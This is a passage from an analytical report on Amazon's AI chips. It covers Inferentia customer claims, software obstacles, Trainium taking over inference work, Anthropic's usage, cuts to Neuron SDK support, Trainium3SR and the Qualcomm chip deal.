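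Rufus also uses a smaller model, the query planner, to classify each question and improve the search for relevant information. According to HKU SPACE's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, Rufus can't begin its answer until the planner has finished. Amazon sped up the planner with parallel decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. As with batching, the chip then reads the weights once for several tokens. In the same article, Dubey reports that responses became twice as fast and inference costs fell by 50 percent. Parallel decoding also works on GPUs, so this gain isn't an advantage of Amazon's chips.

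For Prime Day 2025, AWS (2025) reported over 87,000 Inferentia and Trainium chips, while Gopinath's slides list more than 120,000. The slides repeat the 2024 figures for tokens, energy and cost under the 2025 date, so the AWS number is probably more reliable. Neither source gives separate counts for the two kinds of chip. As Rufus's model became more complex, the team built a way to run it across several Trainium instances, according to HKU SPACE's *How Amazon scaled Rufus by building multi-node inference using AWS Trainium chips*. The team also added models from Bedrock for questions that needed more reasoning, according to HKU SPACE's *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers*.

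### Outside customers

AWS publishes statements from customers on its product pages and blog. These are the main ones with numbers:

| Customer | Use | Instance | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch Computing | Language processing | Inf1 | 80% lower cost | GPUs |
| Money Forward | Business chatbot | Inf1 | 97% lower latency | "Comparable" GPU instances |
| Condé Nast | Recommendations | Inf1 | 72% lower cost | GPU instances |
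| NTT PC | Motion analysis | Inf1 | 90% lower cost, 4.5 times the throughput | "Current-generation" GPU instances |
| Autodesk | Virtual assistant (pilot) | Inf1 | 4.9 times the throughput | G4dn |
| Leonardo.ai | Image generation | Inf2 | 80% lower cost | Not stated |
| Runway | Image and video tools | Inf2 | Up to twice the throughput on some models | "Comparable" GPU instances |
| Fileread | Document search | Inf2 | 33% lower latency, 50% more throughput | G5 |

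Apart from Autodesk's pilot, these reports are good evidence that the chips worked in production for quite different businesses. They don't reliably show what a typical customer would save, because AWS chose which statements to publish and would be unlikely to feature a company that tried the chips and saved nothing. The statements also omit the batch sizes and the software used with the GPUs.

Several of the reported savings are suspiciously large. AWS advertises up to 70 percent lower cost per inference for Inf1, but Finch, Condé Nast and NTT PC all reported savings of more than 70 percent. Leonardo.ai's 80 percent saving means five times the work per dollar, compared with the 1.4 times that AWS claims for Inf2. These companies may have changed more than the chip. A company that replaced a large, mostly idle GPU with a small Inferentia instance would save a lot even if the new chip were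 no faster. Savings also depend on the type of work, and Amazon has attributed Finch's specifically to language translation.

Money Forward's result is the hardest to believe as a comparison of chips. A 97 percent cut in response time makes the chatbot's model about 33 times as fast, and the company reported a further tenfold improvement in initial tests on Inf2. Together, these gains would shorten a one-second response to 3 milliseconds. The GPU version was probably badly configured or overloaded.

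Fileread claims a smaller gain and names the GPU instance. Its two figures may be one measurement, because a server that finishes each request in two-thirds of the time completes 50 percent more of them. A 50 percent gain is plausible because it falls within the range of Biran and Kissos's results for the A10G, the GPU in G5 instances.

Some customers valued being able to get chips at all, which would have mattered when GPUs were scarce. Leonardo.ai mentioned fewer worries about both "capacity availability" and cost.

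### Why some users found the chips hard to adopt

Companies that give up on a chip have little reason to write about it, so difficulties are harder to document than successes. The consulting firm Blend360 gave a detailed account in *Llama Inference in AWS Neuron Devices* (2025). It ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained to answer in the voice of Lord Voldemort, on Inferentia2 and on two GPU instances, the g6.xlarge (with an L4) and the g6e.2xlarge (with an L40S). The last column is calculated from Blend360's times and prices.

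| Instance | Price per hour | Time per 100 characters | Cost per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| g6.xlarge | $0.80 | 1.54 s | $3.45 |
| inf2.8xlarge | $1.97 | 0.77 s | $4.20 |
| g6e.2xlarge | $2.24 | 0.62 s | $3.85 |

Blend360 concluded that the benefits of Inferentia2 were "not clearly decisive" for a model of this size. Inferentia2 had the highest cost per character of the three. This basic test sent Inferentia2 one request at a time, so it doesn't show what a busy server would cost.

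The choice of instance also greatly raised the cost of using the chip. Blend360 advised using at least the 8xlarge, but the xlarge has the same Inferentia2 chip at $0.76 an hour. At the same speed, it would cost $1.62 per million characters, less than half as much as the L4. The obstacle is probably the xlarge's 16 GB of ordinary memory, which is barely as large as the model's weights. A company might get around this by compiling the model on a larger instance and serving it from the xlarge, if the server can load the weights in pieces.

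Users' bigger complaint was the software. They had to recompile the model whenever they changed the sequence length, precision or batch size. Blend360 compared meeting the version requirements to "navigating a labyrinth", and its instructions specify exact versions of the driver, the compiler and several libraries. It also advised against using the Neuron SDK directly without extensive experience.

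Developers can instead use one of three libraries. Optimum Neuron is the easiest, but Blend360 found it generally slower than the other two and limited to models that someone had already compiled. Transformers NeuronX handles more language models but requires compilation. NxD Inference offers the most control but is the hardest to learn. Switching from GPUs takes engineers' time before it saves any money, and a small service may never save enough to cover the cost of that work.

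Some companies whose work resembles Alexa's use GPUs instead. Murf, which makes text-to-speech software, runs its real-time voice model on G5 and G6 GPU instances, according to an AWS case study. How common this is remains unclear, because AWS doesn't publish Inferentia's share of its customers' inference. In 2024 a spokesperson told Entrepreneur that Amazon judged its AI chips by overall usage and customer feedback, not by their share of workloads.

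Amazon has since acknowledged the software problem. Schultz (2026) wrote in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* that moving to new chips had meant "rewriting and revalidating" code that developers had spent months perfecting. Amazon's remedy, TorchNeuron, is meant to run existing PyTorch code after a single configuration change, but Amazon announced it for Trainium, not Inferentia.

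## How Trainium took over the work of inference

TorchNeuron is one of several recent tools that Amazon has built for Trainium but not for Inferentia. According to Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips*, Inferentia was originally for inference and Trainium for training, hence the names. But since December 2024 Amazon has sold each new generation of Trainium for both, and it has released no new Inferentia chip since April 2023.

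### One design under two names

The table lists Amazon's accelerators in the order they became generally available. A linked group is a set of chips with fast connections to each other that let them work together on one model.

| Chip | General availability | Sold for | Core design | Largest linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | December 2019 | Inference | NeuronCore-v1 | 16 chips |
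| Trainium | October 2022 | Training | NeuronCore-v2 | 16 chips |
| Inferentia2 | April 2023 | Inference | NeuronCore-v2 | 12 chips |
| Trainium2 | December 2024 | Both | NeuronCore-v3 | 64 chips |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | Both | NeuronCore-v4 | 144 chips |

Inferentia2 was therefore Amazon's third accelerator, and it probably shares more than its cores with the second, the first Trainium. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, who toured a chip lab with AWS engineers, said in Futurum Group's *AWS Chip Lab Tour* that the two "are the same chip". He said Amazon programs some of the blocks differently and packages the chip a little differently on the board. The published specifications fit this, since both chips have two cores, 32 GB of memory and a peak of 190 teraflops.

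Trainium and Inferentia2 differ most clearly in how their chips are connected. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the first Trainium servers connect their chips in a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip therefore links to four others, while an Inferentia2 chip links to only two. The extra links help in training because chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights.

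If Moorhead is right, Amazon had stopped designing separate chips for inference by 2023, well before it stopped selling them separately. This would also explain why the Rufus team could run the same model on both chips, changing only the number of cores.

### Why language models weakened the split

Training a network takes much more memory than running it. A common training method needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the correction calculated from the latest examples), and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. Inference needs only the two bytes for the weight.

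The next table applies this to four models and shows how many 32 GB chips are needed just to hold each model's parameters. The largest is Ergo, a language model that Amazon released in December 2026. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters.

| Model | Memory for inference | Chips | Memory for training | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
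| BERT base (110 million) | 0.2 GB | 1 | 1.8 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B (8 billion) | 16 GB | 1 | 128 GB | 4 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 350 GB | 11 | 2,800 GB | 88 |
| Ergo (1.1 trillion) | 2,200 GB | 69 | 17,600 GB | 550 |

Training always takes eight times as much memory as inference in this calculation, but the difference matters more for a smaller model like Llama 3 8B. One chip can run it, so only a training server needs an expensive network between chips. For GPT-3 and larger models, both tasks need many chips with fast links. AWS's 2023 argument that inference wastes the faster networking of training instances therefore got weaker as models grew.

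Training now also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training method adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call these answers rollouts, and producing them is the same work as answering a user. A company that trains this way wants hardware that does both training and inference well.

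A cloud provider also has commercial reasons to use one chip for both training and inference. It can rent the same servers to a customer training a model one month and to another serving users the next, and it has to pay to design only one chip.

### Trainium2 and Trainium3 as inference chips

Amazon sold Trainium2 in two versions, one with 16 linked chips and one with 64. SemiAnalysis expected the 64-chip version to be the main one for both training and inference of the largest models. Trainium3 followed a year later. According to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), a group of 144 chips reaches up to 362 petaflops with 8-bit floating-point numbers. That is 2.5 petaflops per chip, about 13 times the peak of Inferentia2.

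Amazon also advertised up to 4.4 times the computing performance and almost four times the memory bandwidth of the largest Trainium2 system. The new system has 2.25 times as many chips, so each chip is roughly twice as fast and has less than 1.8 times the bandwidth. Linking more chips therefore accounts for at least half of the improvement.

AWS changed its marketing around the same time. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* noted a "messaging twist" at the December 2025 launch, where AWS pointed out that customers were using Trainium heavily for inference. By then Trainium was handling most of the inference on Bedrock.

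Inferentia's customers had to rely mostly on AWS's own comparisons, but there is now some outside evidence on Trainium's cost. Xie and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, the firm's public inference benchmark. The result applies to one generation of hardware at current prices, and Amazon sets the price of its own chip.

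Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models and chips, gave the company's account of the change at the AI Infra Summit on September 16, 2026. According to Amazon's summary, the company learned from its leading AI customers and its own expanded research what large language models needed. It applied those lessons to Trainium2, Trainium3 and the plans for Trainium4.

This summary is plausible but too simple, because it leaves out Inferentia2, which AWS had promoted for language models of more than 100 billion parameters. So Amazon first responded to large language models with another Inferentia chip, and settled on Trainium only afterwards.

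DeSantis expects most AI computing to go to inference, including rollouts, so weak demand clearly wasn't why Amazon let Inferentia lapse. He also said Amazon had invested heavily in Trainium's memory, and that the team looks at memory bandwidth per dollar as well as total bandwidth.

Trainium has not displaced GPUs at AWS. AWS head Matt Garman said at re:Invent in December 2026 that the company plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). That is more than the 1.4 million Trainium chips, across all three generations, that AWS had deployed by a press tour earlier that year, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*. These counts don't measure computing power, since the chips differ greatly in speed. Amazon is also designing Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, a connection technology that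 would let Amazon put GPU and Trainium servers in the same racks.

### Anthropic's move to Trainium

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, is the largest known user of Amazon's accelerators. When Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023, it said that Anthropic would build, train and deploy future models on both Trainium and Inferentia. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* dates this commitment to March 2024, when the two companies expanded the partnership. Amazon initially invested $1.25 billion, with an option to increase this to $4 billion, and added another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic then named AWS its primary training partner.

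Claude's inference runs on Trainium today, but it is unclear how much of it ever ran on Inferentia. According to the daily.dev summary, Claude uses more than 1 million Trainium2 chips, and Schultz writes that Project Rainier, Amazon's very large cluster of Trainium chips, is running Claude models. Neither source gives separate figures for training and inference.

The evidence that Anthropic also uses Trainium3 is less direct. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* describes a setting that controls how many of the chip's cores a programmer sees as one. Expert programmers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted groups of one or two, which give them finer control, while most researchers would prefer groups of eight. AWS planned to support only the small groups at first. Anthropic's needs therefore seem to have strongly influenced the design of Trainium3's software, and Anthropic very likely runs production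 inference on that chip as well.

More than 1 million of 1.4 million chips is at least 71 percent. Trainium is used for inference, but a large part of that use comes from one company in which Amazon has invested billions, and whose engineers can program the chip at a low level. Their success doesn't show that an ordinary company would find it easy to use. The customer base is broadening, though. The daily.dev summary also mentions a $50 billion deal under which Amazon will supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

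### What the Neuron software still supports

Inferentia customers depend on the Neuron SDK to compile new models. AWS has steadily reduced what it offers them:

- May 2025: AWS made Inf2 instances available in Seoul.
- June 24, 2025 (Neuron 2.24): AWS limited the Transformers NeuronX library to critical security fixes and said that support would end with version 2.26.
- December 19, 2025 (Neuron 2.27): AWS dropped the ready-made software environments and machine images for Inf1. Customers who use them have to stay on version 2.26.1 or earlier.
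- April 9, 2026 (Neuron 2.29): AWS ended support on Inf2 for TensorFlow, Google's programming framework for neural networks, and advised customers to use PyTorch 2.9. AWS's *Component Release Notes for NxD Inference* (2026) also restricted that library's models to Trainium2 and newer chips.
- July 20, 2026: AWS (2026) released a test version of vLLM Neuron for Trainium2 and Trainium3. It connects the chips to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.
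- August 21, 2026: AWS (2026) still included both Inf1 and Inf2 in its list of instances that work with Neuron.
- October 19, 2026 (Neuron 2.33): AWS released TorchNeuron as a public beta for Trainium2 and Trainium3.
- November 12, 2026: AWS previewed a connection to SGLang, another program for serving models, again only for Trainium2 and Trainium3.

Blend360 compared three libraries in its test. Within about a year, AWS had dropped one of them and ended Inf2 support for the models in another. That left only Optimum Neuron, which was generally the slowest of the three.

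Inferentia2 is also losing one of its advantages over the first chip, the ability to run custom operators written in C++. In October AWS limited the library for these operators to critical fixes and told developers to use NKI, its newer tool for programming the chips directly. But AWS had already said in April that programs written for NKI 0.3.0 do not run on Inf2. Developers who need a new custom operator on Inf2 have to use old software that AWS no longer improves.

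The gap will probably widen, because PyTorch 2.9 is the last version that works with Neuron's older PyTorch software. TorchNeuron supports versions 2.13 and 2.14, but only on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Developers usually write new models for recent versions of PyTorch, so Inf2 customers may have to adapt the code themselves.

A model that already works on Inf2 can keep running with the older software, and AWS still provides regular security patches for the last Inf1 driver (the program the operating system uses to control the chip). A company that classifies text with BERT has little need for new features. The changes matter most to companies that want to adopt each new language model as it comes out, and Inf2 is now a poor choice for them even if its rental price is low.

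The April restriction also applied to the first Trainium, so AWS is retiring an old core design rather than Inferentia in particular. Unlike Trainium, however, Inferentia has no newer chip for its customers to move to.

### Specialized chips for producing tokens

As the distinction between training and inference chips faded, Amazon also began to split up the work of inference. A language model answers a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the weights again for each token.

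The two phases therefore strain different parts of a chip. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is well above the roughly 230 per pass that Inferentia2 needs to keep its engines busy, so arithmetic speed limits prefill, much as it limits training. Memory bandwidth limits decoding unless the batch is large, and a user who wants the fastest possible answer can't wait for a large batch.

In March 2026 AWS announced that it would install chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports that these will work alongside Trainium, and that Cerebras advertises decoding at up to 25 times the speed of GPUs. A combined system suits large, steady workloads. When the mix of short and long prompts keeps changing, one kind of chip would often sit idle, so running both phases on the same chips is still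 better. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna Labs, said that AWS would keep offering cheaper options with Trainium alone.

Nine months later, on December 1, 2026, AWS presented Trainium3SR, a system that combines Trainium3 with Amazon's own new decoding chip (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium3 handles prefill, and the decoding chip keeps its data in SRAM, the fast memory that other chips use for their caches. Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system.

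By a rough calculation, 2,200 tokens per second is far beyond Inferentia2. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Xie and colleagues. At one byte per parameter, that speed would require reading 121 TB of weights per second. The largest Inf2 instance can read 9.8 TB per second, which would limit it to 178 tokens per second for one user even if the whole model fit in its memory. The new system may need less than 121 TB per second if it checks several drafted tokens together, as Rufus's query planner does.

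SRAM takes up much more space on a chip than HBM does for the same amount of data, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. This makes SRAM an expensive way to serve users who would accept a slower answer. AWS has released Trainium3SR only as a limited preview, and the reported speeds alone don't show its cost per token.

The need for such chips may grow with Trainium4, which Amazon plans to launch in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) gives its targets as ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 but five times the memory bandwidth. Unless part of the tenfold gain comes from less precise numbers, the new chip will have to process twice as many tokens per pass to keep its compute engines busy.

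### The Qualcomm deal and the missing Inferentia3

Amazon is also turning to an outside designer. On September 8, 2026, Qualcomm (2026), best known for its smartphone chips, announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of custom chips, with a focus on AI inference. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026) reports that Amazon will get warrants to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each, or about $4 billion in total. Amazon earns the warrants in stages, partly by buying up to $60 billion of server chips and other technology from Qualcomm, according to The National CIO Review's *Qualcomm Lands Multi-Generation AI Chip Deal With Amazon*. It may end up buying much less.

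The French technology site LeMagIT concluded in *Puces IA : contre toute attente, AWS se fournira chez Qualcomm* (2026) that the Qualcomm deal casts doubt on Inferentia's future. It wrote that Inferentia had not changed for two years, but Inferentia2 had been on sale for more than three. The doubt is reasonable, though Trainium had taken over most of the new inference work well before Qualcomm was involved. Qualcomm's announcement does not mention Inferentia, and the companies have not said whether the new chips will replace Inf2 or work alongside Trainium.

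Amazon appears not to have announced Inferentia3. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) includes Trainium3SR and a preview of Trainium4 but no new Inferentia chip, and AWS's Neuron documentation still covers only two generations of Inferentia. Amazon also gave the Trainium name to a system whose new chip does only inference.
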